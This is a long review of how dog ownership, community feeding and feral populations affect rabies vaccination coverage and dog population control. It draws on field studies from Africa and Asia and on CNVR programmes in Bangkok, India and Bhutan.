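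The Namibian figure shows how many owned dogs roam but not how many dogs are unowned, because interviewers asked households only about their own animals. The same is true of Itezhi-tezhi, where nobody counted dogs in the street.

The Lusaka results are harder to interpret. The estimate included no community dogs, yet 85 of 530 households (16%) told Chazya and colleagues that they cared for unowned dogs. Nearly all gave food, 35 gave shelter and 19 gave veterinary care. Some of these dogs may have belonged to a neighbour, as people who feed a dog do not always know whose it is. A small number of unowned dogs could also fall within the estimate's error. For 39% of the owned dogs in the survey, the team had to fill in whether owners confined them, and did so at random for about half of these.

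The Zambian estimates for Kalambabakali are also uncertain. In one of its four zones, the model's estimate was 15 unowned dogs (credible interval 0 to 76). That is still small compared with the 872 owned dogs that interviewers recorded across the four zones.

In Guatemala and the Philippines, where unowned dogs were more common, most dogs on the street still had owners. The shares in the table imply that owned dogs made up 76% to 91% of roaming dogs in the Guatemalan communities and about 65% in Ilocos Norte. This pattern does not hold everywhere. Many free-roaming dogs in India are unowned, so Meunier and colleagues consider household surveys less suitable there, though adequate in Tanzania, Malawi and Chad.

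### Campaigns that rely on owners

If most dogs have owners, a vaccination campaign can ask people to bring them. Kaneko and colleagues followed a free campaign held in Kalambabakali over a weekend in May 2016. Officials put up posters a week ahead and toured the area with loudspeakers, then vaccinated dogs for half a day in each of the four zones, at a cattle dip, two schools and a chief's home. Coverage of owned dogs ranged from 20.9% to 52.6%, and only 152 of 333 dog-owning households took part.

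Three weeks later the officials returned to the same sites, after interviewers had left flyers with the households they visited. Coverage rose to between 57.9% and 77.8%, but two zones remained below 70%. The study projected that coverage of 70% would fall to 43.7% within a year. At that rate, coverage in even the best zone would have fallen to about a third if the officials had not come back.

Chazya and colleagues compared two ways of vaccinating dogs. In Lusaka, teams waited at 13 fixed sites and vaccinated 6,054 dogs, short of their target of 10,000. The target was itself too low, because planners had assumed one dog for every 45 people and the survey found one for every 14.5. After adjusting for distance from the sites, the researchers estimated coverage of 52%, including dogs that private vets had vaccinated. In Itezhi-tezhi, teams vaccinated at fixed sites and then went door to door,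 and coverage reached 70%. The two places differ in many other ways, and both figures rely on owners' reports, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Vaccination coverage in Itezhi-tezhi suggests that roaming does not necessarily keep owned dogs from being vaccinated. Coverage there was 74% among roaming dogs and 67% among dogs that owners always confined. In Lusaka, it was 68% among confined dogs and only 25% among dogs that always roamed, although the 25% figure comes from few animals.

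Vaccination coverage in northern Namibia was lower still. About half of the dog-owning households interviewed by Tenzin and colleagues said they had vaccinated their dogs in the 2020 campaign, and the reported vaccinations covered 38.6% of dogs. The true figure may have been lower, because the interviewers chose households around the cattle pens where vaccinators often work.

In Bali, Arief and colleagues found that owners had vaccinated 91.4% of adult dogs but 43.9% of dogs under a year old. Rabies cases fell markedly after each of the island's first campaigns, but the virus kept circulating at a low level.

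Estimates of vaccination coverage in Ilocos Norte varied with the dog count used. About 38,000 dogs were vaccinated each year from 2013 to 2015. Valenzuela and colleagues calculated average coverage of 50% from the 2013 dog census, 25.6% from a 2014 household survey, and 13.7% from the 2016 survey, which included unowned dogs. The lowest estimate would be below the critical share even for an R0 of 1.2, yet confirmed rabies cases in dogs fell from eight in 2012 to none in 2014 and 2015. Owners interviewed in 2016 also reported that 38.8% of their dogs were vaccinated, so the largest population estimate may be too high, or the records may have missed some vaccinations.

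N'Djamena had about one confirmed case of dog rabies a week before its dog vaccination campaigns of 2012 and 2013, according to *The importance of dog population contact network structures in rabies transmission*. Pilot campaigns in 2003 and 2006 had shown that owners would bring their dogs if the vaccine was free, according to *The Importance of a Participatory and Integrated One Health Approach*. The large campaigns also used fixed sites, and district and neighbourhood chiefs helped inform the public, according to *Cost Description and Comparative Cost Efficiency of Post-Exposure Prophylaxis*. Vaccination coverage in one part of the city reached an estimated 67%.

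After the two campaigns, nobody reported a rabies case for nine months. New cases appeared south of the Chari river in October 2014, and the first one north of it in January 2016. The authorities relied on people to report suspect dogs, so some cases may have gone unnoticed during those nine months. The review *One Health* says that a single campaign with at least 70% coverage prevents transmission from dogs to people for six years or more. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because rabid dogs returned to N'Djamena so soon after two campaigns.

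### The owned dogs that campaigns miss

Puppies are the largest identifiable group. In Kalambabakali, vaccinators turned away dogs under three months old, following the vaccine maker's instructions and national guidelines. These puppies made up 16.7% of all dogs, so the campaign could not have covered more than about 83%. To reach 70% of all dogs, it would have had to vaccinate 84% of the older ones. Kaneko and colleagues recommend including the youngest puppies. Arief and colleagues add that people commonly think puppies are too young for the vaccine, although even very young ones respond well to it.

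Vaccinating puppies at the annual campaign would miss those born afterwards. In the Sanur census, owners and carers reported that 16% of puppies under four months were vaccinated, against 67.5% of dogs aged seven or more. The Sanur team therefore suggested offering vaccination between campaigns. Vaccination rates differed much less by confinement than by age, at 54% for roaming dogs and 58% for those kept in a house or yard.

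Some owners cannot take an adult dog to a vaccination site. About 24% of the Kalambabakali households that stayed away said they had been unable to restrain their dogs, and 42% of owners in Lusaka could not easily walk theirs on a leash. A dog that is calm at home may be impossible to lead past other dogs if it has never worn a leash. Door-to-door vaccination avoids the journey but needs more staff and money. Tenzin and colleagues favour adding oral vaccine in Namibia, where field trials had gone well. Kaneko and colleagues are more cautious, because oral vaccines can be less effective than injections and people or other animals may come into contact with them.

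Distance matters even for owners who can handle their dogs. In Lusaka, 95% of the owners who came to a site walked or carried their dog there. Coverage was 58% among dogs living within 200 metres of a site and 41% among those more than 1,500 metres away. Chazya and colleagues calculated that putting every owner within 500 metres of a site would take more than 450 sites and raise coverage only to about 60%.

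Many owners do not hear about vaccination campaigns. In Lusaka, 24% of owners had not known about the campaign, and another 22% found out only after it had begun. In Itezhi-tezhi, where organisers put more effort into publicity, 9% had not known. Of the Namibian households that did not vaccinate their dogs, 43.6% said they were unaware of the campaign. Kaneko and colleagues heard the same from 32% of the households that stayed away, but suspect that some people used this as an easy excuse.

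Price also keeps people away. Most owners in Kalambabakali who had previously paid for a vaccination had paid 10 kwacha, about one US dollar, but the median owner was willing to pay only half that, and 32% wanted it free. Owners who do pay tend to have the dogs that matter least for transmission. Of the 34 surveyed dogs that private vets had vaccinated in Lusaka, 24 were always confined. Chazya and colleagues suggest leaving such dogs to private vets so that free government campaigns can concentrate on roaming dogs.

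Owners who value their dogs more also seem more likely to vaccinate them. In Lusaka, owners who gave the most positive answers about their dogs had vaccinated 85% of them, compared with 51% to 59% for other owners.

### What an owner's claim gives a programme

When someone claims a dog, a programme has a person to ask about it. The Kalambabakali officials could find out why half the dogs had stayed away, leave flyers with their owners and come back. The second round raised coverage by 37 percentage points in the zone where it had been lowest.

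Owners can also usually hold their dogs. In Sanur, nearly 95% of owned dogs responded well when their owners called and tried to pet them. Only 41% of unowned dogs did so for an interviewer, so the team concluded that vaccinators would need trained catchers mainly for unowned dogs. Owned dogs also seem to be better cared for, as 6% were thin or emaciated, compared with 23% of unowned dogs.

An owner may claim a dog without confining it or having it vaccinated. Almost all the dogs in the Namibian survey had an owner, yet they roamed and depended on a vaccination campaign that reached fewer than two in five of them. Ownership can also end without anyone recording it. The Sanur team suspected that owners had abandoned many of the unowned dogs, but people rarely admit to abandoning a dog. The unowned dogs were in poor condition, which suggested that they did not live long. Short lives could keep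 their number low even if owners abandoned dogs often.

### Registration, leash and confinement rules

The Philippines has one of the fuller sets of rules. Its Anti-Rabies Act of 2007 covers dog vaccination and responsible ownership, gives duties to national and local government, and sets penalties. Every town and city in the province of Ilocos Norte also has its own rabies ordinance. Even so, 53% of owned dogs there, roughly 115,000 animals, roamed in 2016. Most of them would count as strays under the act's definition while they were out.

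Ilocos Norte also registers dogs, but counts from registration and volunteers' censuses included no more than 77,000 owned dogs, while the 2016 survey estimated 217,000. If the survey is right, the official counts missed about two thirds of owned dogs. Kaneko and colleagues list poor registration among the reasons rabies persists in so many countries.

Where no register links a dog to its owner, officials rely on papers and marks. Owners in Bali often lost their vaccination cards, and owners in Namibia usually could not show a certificate. In Zambia, vaccinators sprayed dogs with paint that was meant to last only long enough for a survey. Most dogs in rural Zambia roam without a collar or chain, so a bite victim may have to ask around to find out who owns the dog.

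None of these studies tested whether a leash or confinement rule reduces roaming or rabies. Owners in urban Bali may let fewer dogs roam when their dogs are in danger. They let 15% of their dogs roam in subvillages where authorities had recently killed dogs, compared with 34% in other urban subvillages. In rural subvillages, owners let more than 90% roam whether or not authorities had recently killed dogs. A rural household that keeps a guard dog may have no fence, so a confinement rule would require the household to build one or chain the dog.

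## Community dogs, cared for by many and claimed by no one

Several people feed a community dog, but nobody confines it or claims to own it. Field teams disagree about how many caregivers such a dog needs. *Impact Assessment of Free-Roaming Dog Population Management by CNVR in Greater Bangkok* (Hiby, Rungpatana and colleagues, 2023) describes a programme that counts a dog as a community dog if at least one person, household or business cares for it regularly without claiming it. *The Impact of Catch-Neuter-Vaccinate-Return (CNVR) on Greater Bangkok Residents' Attitudes and Behaviours*, a later study of the same city, requires care from several people rather than a single household. A dog fed regularly by one person who denies owning it meets only the first definition.

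The Bangkok teams find out a dog's status by asking at nearby homes and businesses. If the dog has an owner, the team needs the owner's written consent to sterilise it. The definition of a community dog gives its caregivers no right to refuse sterilisation, even if they have fed the dog for years.

### What caregivers do and leave undone

Toukhsati, Phillips and colleagues (2012), in *Semi-Ownership and Sterilisation of Cats and Dogs in Thailand*, interviewed 494 Thai adults by telephone in March 2011. They found that 71 (14%) were "semi-owners" of a dog, meaning they regularly cared for one they did not own. About half of the 71 thought the dog belonged to someone else, so many of these dogs were probably neighbours' pets. Only 24 people (5% of the sample) thought the dog had no owner, and 12 more were unsure.

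About three quarters of the 71 did not think they were the main person looking after the dog, which may help explain why only 12 said the dog was sterilised. Of the other 59, about 80% said they did not intend to have it sterilised soon.

Religion was one obstacle to sterilisation. Many Thai Buddhists gain merit by feeding stray animals, but most of these caregivers did not think sterilisation fitted their beliefs. Caregivers were more willing to have dogs sterilised if they saw it as compatible with their religion, thought people important to them would approve, and felt the decision was theirs to make. A caregiver who shares a dog with the rest of the street has little reason to think the decision is theirs. The evidence is weak because the study tested more than 20 possible influences in a sample of 59 people, and only about one in eight of the people reached agreed to be interviewed.

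Survey estimates of the number of caregivers depend on the question asked. In an online survey of 757 Greater Bangkok residents in 2020, Hiby and colleagues asked whether anyone at home fed street dogs, and 20% said yes. *Situational Analysis of Cat Ownership and Cat Caring Behaviors*, an Australian study, found that 9% of respondents fed cats they did not own, but a follow-up question showed that only 3% to 4% fed cats they presumed had no owner.

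### Feeling like an owner

Researchers have studied the step from feeding to owning more closely in cats than in dogs. In *Cat Ownership Perception and Caretaking Explored in an Internet Survey*, Zito, Vankan and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,013 Australians about 1,305 cats. They defined a semi-owner as someone who had known a cat for at least a month and fed it frequently or always, but did not regard it as theirs. Owners reported that 98% of their cats were sterilised, while semi-owners reported 47%.

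Part of that gap arises because semi-owners did not know whether 33 of their 98 cats were sterilised. Of the other 65, 71% were. Even so, semi-owned cats were more likely to have had kittens.

Among people who had not set out to get a cat, those who had known the cat for three years or more had 15 times the odds of regarding it as theirs, compared with those who had known it for less than six months. People were also more likely to feel like owners if the cat was friendly and healthy. They were less likely to feel that way if feeding strays made them feel good, perhaps because they enjoyed feeding but did not want the duties of an owner.

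The survey could not show whether feeling like an owner leads people to sterilise a cat, or whether having a cat sterilised makes them feel like owners. Some evidence supports the second explanation. *Cat Caring Behaviors and Ownership Status of Residents Enrolling a Cat* reports that about 12% of participants in an Australian free sterilisation programme had previously thought of themselves as only feeding or caring for the cat, but were willing to take formal ownership by the time they took part. They had volunteered, so other feeders might respond differently.

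A dog's owner may have to register it, restrain it and pay if it bites someone, so free surgery alone may not persuade people to claim a dog they feed. One household can also take in a cat more easily than a large dog that many neighbors feed.

### Community dogs in Bangladesh

*Chasing rabies herd immunity* (Swedberg, Siddiqi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many dogs in four parts of Bangladesh had no owner and compared three ways of vaccinating dogs there. The team did the fieldwork between July and September 2018. Two sites were in the cities of Chittagong and Narayanganj, which had more than 40,000 people per square kilometre. The other two, Sreepur and Meghna, were peri-urban areas with about 1,000.

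The researchers combined street counts with interviews at 2,442 households.

| Area | Owned and roaming | Community | Owned and confined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sites | 63.5% | 29.7% | 6.8% |
| Urban | 56.0% | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| Peri-urban | 76.8% | 17.3% | 5.9% |

If vaccinators reached every owned dog but no community dog, they would cover 83% of dogs in the peri-urban areas and 63% in the cities. A campaign that relied on owners could therefore not reach the 70% target in these cities.

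The community share is what remains after subtracting owned roaming dogs from the street estimate, so it includes any feral or recently abandoned dogs. Nobody established whether people fed the dogs in this remainder. The share is also based on only 182 owned dogs. If households had failed to mention one in ten of their roaming dogs, the true community share would be about 23% instead of 29.7%.

For the vaccination trial, the researchers divided each site into three zones and randomly assigned a method to each. In one zone, teams caught dogs in the street, vaccinated them and let them go, which was the usual method in Bangladesh. In another, teams did the same but used daily data from a smartphone app to decide where to go next. In the third, small clinics moved between markets, schools and mosques every two or three hours.

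| Method | Dogs vaccinated | Dogs per vaccinator per day | Coverage by street count | Average of three coverage estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch, vaccinate and release | 4,000 | 36.6 | 47% | 37% |
| The same, guided by daily data | 4,391 | 40.2 | 69% | 45% |
| Moving clinics | 804 | 18.2 | 27% | 16% |

The moving clinics did significantly worse than the teams guided by daily data. They had at most half as many teams, which explains part of the gap in coverage, but each vaccinator also reached fewer than half as many dogs. The difference between the two catching methods could be due to chance. Swedberg and colleagues suggest that the Bangladeshi teams already knew their areas well enough to manage without the daily data.

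Estimates of overall vaccination coverage ranged from 16% to 51%, depending on how the researchers counted dogs. The 51% figure is the share of dogs in the street that had the vaccinators' paint mark. It is probably too high, because 73% of the area the researchers surveyed overlapped with the vaccinators' routes. The 16% and 24% figures come from dividing the number of vaccinated dogs by two estimates of the total dog population.

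Planners had assumed one dog for every 100 people, or about 25,400 dogs across the four sites, but the surveys gave an estimate of about 37,900. The national programme had reported average coverage above 80% in the districts it vaccinated. Swedberg and colleagues suspect that underestimates of the dog population and badly placed surveys inflated such figures. They expect that Bangladesh will need catching teams to reach 70% nationally, perhaps with oral vaccine for dogs that nobody can catch.

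### How CNVR works

Once a team has caught a dog to vaccinate it, it can also sterilise it. The largest programme described here is run by Soi Dog Foundation, a Thai animal charity, in Greater Bangkok. Its teams work through the city district by district:

1. Catchers survey the district, ask who looks after each dog, and enlist owners and feeders to help them reach the dogs.
2. Early in the morning, they catch unowned dogs and collect the others from owners and caregivers.
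3. Vans take the dogs to a temporary clinic, often in a temple or community centre. Vets examine and sterilise them, vaccinate them against rabies, and tattoo one ear with a code for the date and place.
4. When the dogs have recovered, usually on the same day, the team returns them to their owners or to where it caught them.
5. When only the hardest dogs to catch remain, the catchers count dogs along a sample route. If they have reached more than 80%, the team moves to the next district. After the last district, it starts again.

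India's rules also require teams to return each dog to the place where they caught it, but only after three days of care.

The case for returning dogs rests on the idea that a street can feed only so many of them. If a team takes the dogs away, the food remains. More of the surviving dogs' puppies live to adulthood, and other dogs move in, many of them fertile and unvaccinated. A dog that is sterilised, vaccinated and returned keeps eating the food and holding its place, but it cannot breed, or spread rabies while its vaccine lasts. The population then shrinks slowly as dogs die of other causes.

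This is plausible, but the evidence that returned dogs keep others out is weak. The 2019 review by Smith and colleagues suggests that new dogs replacing those killed may be why killing has little lasting effect in computer models. It found no field study that measured the effect of killing on dog numbers. In Bangkok, new dogs kept appearing even though the teams had returned the old ones.

### How many females a programme must sterilise

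A rough calculation shows why programmes need to reach most females. *Changes in free-roaming dog population demographics and health* (Smith, Kartal and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that almost half of India's free-roaming females become pregnant each year, that 18% of puppies survive to one year, and that dogs live for less than four years. If the average litter has 5.5 puppies, half of them female, then 100 adult females produce about 50 litters a year. Those litters include about 137 female puppies, of which about 25 survive to one year. The population is stable if 25 of the 100 adults die each year.

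Sterilising half the females would halve the number of puppies, but each puppy would have less competition for food. If puppy survival doubled as a result, the remaining mothers would still replace every dog that died. In general, if survival can rise by a factor of g, the population shrinks only when the sterilised share of females is greater than 1 − 1/g. That threshold is 50% if survival can double and 67% if it can triple.

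Field evidence suggests a similar share. Smith and colleagues note that dog numbers fell in the Indian cities of Jaipur, Jodhpur and Ranchi, where programmes kept sterilisation at 65% or more for several years.

Hiby and colleagues cite simulations in which doing many operations at the start reduces a population more than spreading the same number evenly over the years. Early operations also prevent the birth of females that would have had litters of their own. The Bangkok teams therefore finish one district before starting the next.

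An uneven sterilisation programme can leave fertile dogs living near sterilised ones. *Free-Roaming Dog Population Estimation* found coverage of 19% in one ward of Dhaka and 55% in another after up to two years of catch-neuter-vaccinate-return (CNVR). *Demographic characteristics of free-roaming dogs (FRD) in rural and urban India* reports that sterilised dogs in the Indian city of Panchkula were more common in residential areas than elsewhere, probably because they were easier to catch there.

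When a programme stops, the sterilised share falls as sterilised dogs die and fertile ones replace them. In Jamshedpur, India, the clinic's records end in December 2016. In the areas where teams had worked, the share of females that were sterilised fell from 73% in November 2016 to 63% a year later and 53% in December 2018. At that rate, a district that reached 80% would drop below 65% after about 16 months. Teams therefore need to return every year or so, and probably for as long as owners keep abandoning dogs.

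### Results in Jaipur, Jodhpur, Bangkok and Jamshedpur

The figures for Jaipur and Jodhpur come from the 2019 review by Smith and colleagues.

| Place | Sterilisation achieved | Change in dogs on the street | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaipur, 8 years | 65% of females | Fell by 28% | No comparison area |
| Jodhpur, 2 years | 62% to 87% of dogs | Fell significantly in three of five areas | Short period, no comparison area |
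| Greater Bangkok, 2016 to 2021 | Target of 80% in each district | Fell by 25% to 31%, depending on the calculation | No survey between 2016 and 2020 |
| Jamshedpur, 2014 to 2018 | At most 61% of dogs | Rose in treated and untreated areas | Simple counts, which miss some dogs |

Even the successful programmes worked slowly. A fall of 28% in eight years is about 4% a year, and at that rate a population takes 17 years to halve. In Jodhpur, dog numbers fell in the areas with 62%, 66% and 67% coverage but did not change in the area with 87%. Two years may have been too short to see the effect of fewer births, or dogs may have moved in from elsewhere.

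Teams in Greater Bangkok carried out 286,969 operations between July 2016 and September 2021, nearly three times the 102,490 free-roaming dogs that the city authorities had counted there in 2010. The official count was therefore probably far too low. Surveys of the same 20 routes found an average of 2.66 dogs per kilometre in 2016, 2.47 in 2020 and 1.83 in 2021, so most of the fall came between 2020 and 2021.

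Over that same year, the share of dogs with a collar or other sign of human care rose from 45% to 80%. Hiby and colleagues think that CNVR made people value the dogs more, but such a large change in one year suggests that the surveyors may also have recorded dogs differently. Dog numbers did fall faster on routes where teams had sterilised more dogs, however, which is good evidence that the operations had some effect.

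The clearest change in Bangkok was in breeding, with the share of females that were visibly nursing falling from 23.4% in 2016 to 0.9% in 2020. Dog numbers had hardly fallen by then, and routes with more nursing mothers did not have more puppies. The researchers concluded that many new dogs were pets that their owners had abandoned or lost. CNVR cannot prevent this unless it also reaches owned dogs.

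In Jamshedpur, Humane Society International, an animal welfare charity, and its partners sterilised 20,915 dogs between 2013 and 2016. Surveyors counted an average of 132 dogs per survey in treated areas in November 2014 and 144 in December 2018. In untreated areas the average rose from 181 to 210. The sterilised share of females in treated areas passed 65% in only one of eight surveys, so the programme may not have kept it high enough for long enough. The programme had some effect on breeding, as the chance of seeing a nursing female fell in treated areas and rose in untreated ones.

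### Sterilisation and rabies

*Evaluating the role of surgical sterilisation in canine rabies control* reports that WHO recommends sterilisation only as an addition to vaccination, once vaccination coverage is high and sterilisation has separate funding. CNVR programmes do both at once, so it is hard to tell which one reduces rabies.

Laboratories confirmed 234 animal rabies cases in Greater Bangkok during the five-year programme, and the number of cases fell by an average of 5.7% a month. Months with more operations had fewer cases, but the programme was growing while cases were falling, so this pattern could appear even if the operations had no effect. The government was also vaccinating owned dogs during those years.

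Bhutan has had the most striking success. The king ordered a national programme after decades of dog control had failed to stop the free-roaming population from growing. The programme sterilised every free-roaming dog in the country in less than two years, according to WOAH's *Bhutan achieves sterilisation of all the country's free-roaming dogs* (2023). WOAH's *How vaccination is powering Bhutan's rabies control success* reports a dog population of more than 100,000 and vaccination coverage of 90%. WHO (2026) confirmed in September that Bhutan had eliminated dog-transmitted human rabies as a public health problem, the first country in WHO's South-East Asia Region to do so.

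The claim of 100% sterilisation is hard to verify, because teams cannot count dogs they never see. Vaccination alone might explain the fall in rabies. With the turnover rate of 0.5 used earlier, coverage of 90% would still be about 55% a year later, which is above the critical share for most estimates of R0. Bhutan's programme also goes beyond CNVR. The Ministry of Agriculture and Livestock lists digital identification and registration of pets among its aims, which should make it easier to trace people who abandon their dogs. The government has since handed the work to local authorities, and the programme's success will depend on whether they keep catching new dogs.

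### What the 2019 review found

The review by Smith and colleagues covers 39 papers from 15 countries, published between 1977 and 2018. It compares sterilisation, sheltering and killing, alone and in combination. About a quarter of the studies came from India.

Sterilisation had the largest effect on dog numbers. Reductions in field studies ranged from 12% in 18 months to 40% in 12 years, although some studies found no change. Models predicted reductions of 14% to 78% over 20 years, depending on how many dogs were sterilised. Sterilised dogs were often in better condition and had fewer injuries, but in some places they had more ticks and skin disease, possibly caught in crowded clinics.

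In one model, sheltering reduced the number of dogs on the street by 3% over ten years, while sterilisation reduced it by 34%. But the modellers had increased sterilisation by 20% to 40% a year and sheltering by only 10%, so the comparison favoured sterilisation. Sheltering had no effect in two other models.

In models, killing dogs reduced their numbers quickly, but the effect faded. In one model, sterilising dogs cut the population by 75% over 20 years, while killing them cut it by about 13%, given the same chance of catching a dog. Killing also reduced rabies in models, but in every model that included vaccination, killing reduced it less than vaccination alone or vaccination with sterilisation.

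The evidence was poor. Of the 23 papers based on field data, only four had a control population and only one repeated its test in several places. About a third of them did not report what share of dogs the programme had treated. Of the 36 papers on both owned and unowned roaming dogs, 26 combined them into one group, so they cannot show whether a method works differently for community dogs. Smith and colleagues judge that very few of the studies allow firm conclusions. The ranking of the three methods therefore relies heavily on models, whose results depend on assumptions about how quickly new dogs replace the old ones.

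### The dispute over feeding

Critics argue that feeding street dogs increases their number and keeps them close to people. Defenders reply that feeding makes the dogs tame enough to catch. Each argument has several premises, some better supported than others.

The critics start from the widely accepted premise that food limits how many dogs a street can support. The case for CNVR depends on this premise too. In the Bangladesh study, human population density explained 83% of the variation in dog density between zones. But zones with more people have more rubbish and more owned dogs as well as more feeders, so the figure does not show how much feeding matters.

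Critics also need to show that handouts add significantly to the food that dogs would find anyway. Bhalla, Kemmers and colleagues (2021) reported in *'Stray appetites'* that dogs in Bangalore ate at bakeries, houses and garbage piles. A feeding ban might make little difference where rubbish is plentiful. If households provide most of the food, a ban could reduce the number of dogs, but only by letting some starve or driving them elsewhere. None of the 39 papers in the 2019 review tested a feeding ban.

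The next premise is that well-fed dogs have more puppies that survive. Toukhsati and colleagues think this is likely in Thailand, where few semi-owned dogs were sterilised, but they did not measure breeding. Feeding does not lead to more puppies, however, if the dogs are sterile. In Bangkok, a fifth of households were still feeding street dogs in 2020, when fewer than 1% of females were nursing.

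Finally, critics hold that feeding brings dogs and people together, which leads to bites and other trouble. In the Bangkok survey, 59% of residents did not accept the dogs on their street, and 40% reported trouble with dogs in the past month, including barking and worry about the dogs' welfare. The survey did not compare streets where people fed dogs with streets where they did not. Residents of districts without intensive CNVR had 67% higher odds of reporting trouble than residents of districts with it, although both groups were equally likely to feed dogs. This suggests that sterilisation, or something else that differed between the districts, mattered more than feeding.

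The defenders' main premise, that feeding makes dogs easier to catch, has some indirect support. Handlers in Jamshedpur caught 62% of the dogs by hand and needed nets for 36%. In Sanur, two in five unowned dogs, some of them with caregivers, responded well to an interviewer. Dogs that are wary of people are often difficult or impossible to catch. But no study described here compared fed dogs with unfed ones, and people may prefer to feed dogs that are already friendly.

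Tameness is of little use unless a team comes to catch the dogs, so defenders must also assume that someone arranges to have them vaccinated and sterilised. The Thai telephone survey shows that caregivers often do not, since only 17% of the dogs they looked after were known to be sterilised.

The critics' case is therefore strongest where people feed dogs that nobody sterilises, and the defenders' is strongest where teams visit regularly and feeders help them. A feeder who sees the same dogs every morning can also notice a new one and report it before it breeds.

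## Unowned and feral dogs

"Unowned" below refers only to dogs with neither an owner nor a regular caregiver, so it excludes community dogs. Many unowned dogs live near people and feed on waste around rubbish tips, markets and slaughterhouses. They tolerate people but do not depend on anyone in particular. Feral dogs avoid people, although they may visit a tip for food.

*Spatial distribution and population dynamics of free-roaming (stray and semi-domiciled) dogs* (De Santi, de Castro and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,125 dogs caught on the streets of Foz do Iguaçu, a Brazilian border city. The researchers searched the neighbourhood for each dog's owner and could not confirm one for 452 dogs (40%). Only 36 were neighbourhood dogs with known caregivers. Some of the 452 may have had owners who were out that day, but the share without a confirmed owner is far higher than in Sanur.

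Feral dogs are much rarer. Boitani and colleagues cite a 1981 census that put Italy's free-roaming dogs at about 800,000, and they estimate that about 10% of these were feral.

### Do these dogs replace themselves?

A programme has to deal with unowned dogs themselves if they raise enough puppies to replace the dogs that die, but with owners if the population depends on lost and abandoned pets.

In the early 1970s, the ecologist Alan Beck pioneered a version of mark-resight that used photographs instead of collars or paint. He estimated that Baltimore had about 232 street dogs per square kilometre, according to *Population and Social Biology of Free-Ranging Dogs, Canis familiaris* (Daniels and Bekoff, 1989). Most of the dogs were alone. But photographic counts do not show whether a dog was born on the street, abandoned there or let out that morning.

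Researchers disagree about how many of the dogs that live on waste are former pets. Raymond Coppinger, who studied dogs at the Mexico City dump, and his co-author Lorna Coppinger argue that village and dump dogs "are not mongrels or strays" (Anchorage Daily News, 2016). They say lost pets sometimes join these groups but do not account for them. That is plausible where food is plentiful all year. But the Sanur team suspected that many of the unowned dogs there were abandoned pets, and in Bangkok new dogs kept appearing after breeding had almost stopped. Both views may be right for the places studied.

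The evidence that new arrivals sustain the population is clearer for feral dogs. In *Comparative Social Ecology of Feral Dogs and Wolves*, Boitani and Ciucci (1995) used a three-year study in Abruzzo, in the mountains east of Rome, to conclude that feral dogs are "not reproductively self-sustaining". Many of the young died, and the dogs relied indirectly on people for food and for new dogs to join them.

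Daniels and Bekoff watched feral dogs around a dump on the Navajo reservation in the south-western United States from June 1983 to December 1984. They counted at least 12 juveniles and adults. Five females had 18 known puppies, and the researchers saw only six of them after the age of four months. That is 1.2 survivors per litter, of which about 0.6 would be female. If half of those females died before breeding, a mother with one litter a year would need more than three years of breeding to replace herself.

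Over the same 18 months, people on the reservation abandoned at least 54 dogs, nine times the number of wild-born puppies known to have survived. About two thirds of the abandoned dogs whose sex was known were female. Females also outnumbered males by about 3.5 to 1 among the feral dogs, while most dogs in the nearby towns were male. This is what one would expect if townspeople abandoned unwanted females and some of them joined the packs, as one abandoned puppy certainly did.

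Daniels and Bekoff called the question of self-maintenance "undetermined", since some of the missing puppies could have moved away. There is also some evidence that feral dogs can maintain their numbers. eXtension's *Feral Dogs*, a guide to managing wildlife damage, notes that puppies born in autumn and winter have survived even in harsh climates, and describes an Alaskan pack in which the same female gave birth two years running. But if only one female in a pack breeds, the pack has even fewer puppies to replace its dead.

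Feral packs near towns would therefore probably shrink if people stopped abandoning dogs, although the evidence comes from a few small groups. It is less clear whether dogs at a large rubbish tip would also decline.

### Catching, baiting and sheltering

An unowned dog has no owner to help vaccinators, bring it back for a booster, report its death or confine it after it bites someone. A rabid dog usually dies within ten days of showing symptoms, so a bite victim can avoid a full course of vaccine if somebody can watch the dog and it stays healthy.

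Catching dogs with nets has achieved high vaccination coverage in some places. *Response to a Rabies Epidemic, Bali, Indonesia, 2008–2011* (Putra, Hampson and colleagues, 2013) describes six-person teams that the Bali Animal Welfare Association trained to net dogs. Between December 2009 and July 2010, the teams went door to door in two regencies and vaccinated 73,000 dogs. Surveys of collared dogs in the following days indicated 70% coverage in almost every subvillage. But more than 90% of Bali's dogs have owners, and residents could tell the teams where to find them.

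In Goa, where many more dogs are unowned, teams of five to eight caught dogs by hand or net, and a second team searched each zone for any they had missed. When Meunier and colleagues surveyed the streets within two days, an average of only 45% of the roaming dogs had the vaccinators' paint mark, and coverage varied widely between zones. Even small gaps can matter, and a rubbish tip full of dogs that nobody can catch could be one. In the model of Bali in *Designing Programs for Eliminating Canine Rabies from Islands*, leaving out areas with less than 0.5% of the island's dogs put elimination at risk.

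With oral vaccine, vaccinators do not need to catch dogs. They hand out or leave edible baits, each containing a sachet of vaccine that the dog must bite through for the vaccine to reach the lining of its mouth and throat. Programmes in Europe and Canada have used baits to control rabies in foxes, which are impractical to vaccinate by hand.

Vaccine baits suit dogs that accept food but not handling. A vaccinator who hands them out can see whether the dog chews the sachet or swallows it whole, and can pick up what is left. Baits left at a rubbish tip at night might reach feral dogs, but nobody would know which animals ate them, and children could find the uneaten ones. Coverage is also harder to check with baits, because a team cannot mark a dog with paint or a collar without touching it.

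Shelters take dogs off the street without killing them, but Smith and colleagues note that more dogs often enter shelters than leave them. Countries such as Italy, where the law forbids killing healthy dogs to control their numbers, can end up keeping dogs for life in overcrowded shelters. The number of places needed is the yearly intake multiplied by the average stay in years. A town that takes in 1,000 dogs a year and keeps each for five years needs 5,000 places. If it finds homes for half of them within a few weeks, it still needs more than 2,500.

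### How killing lowers vaccination coverage

Shooting or poisoning can kill dogs that no vaccinator can hold, but the effect on rabies depends on which dogs die and what replaces them.

Suppose a town has 1,000 dogs, 600 of them vaccinated, and a team kills 300 at random. On average, 180 of the dead dogs were vaccinated, which leaves 420 vaccinated dogs among 700, so coverage is still 60%. If unvaccinated newcomers then bring the population back to 1,000, coverage falls to 42%.

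If coverage is c and a campaign kills a share k of the dogs at random, coverage after full replacement is c × (1 − k). Normal turnover then lowers it further. At the turnover rate of 0.5 used earlier, coverage of 42% falls to about 25% after a year. Without the killing, it would fall from 60% to about 36%, just above the critical share for an R0 of 1.5.

If the team had caught the same 300 dogs and vaccinated the 120 that needed it, coverage would have risen to 72%. This comparison slightly favors vaccination, because a team can shoot some dogs it could never catch.

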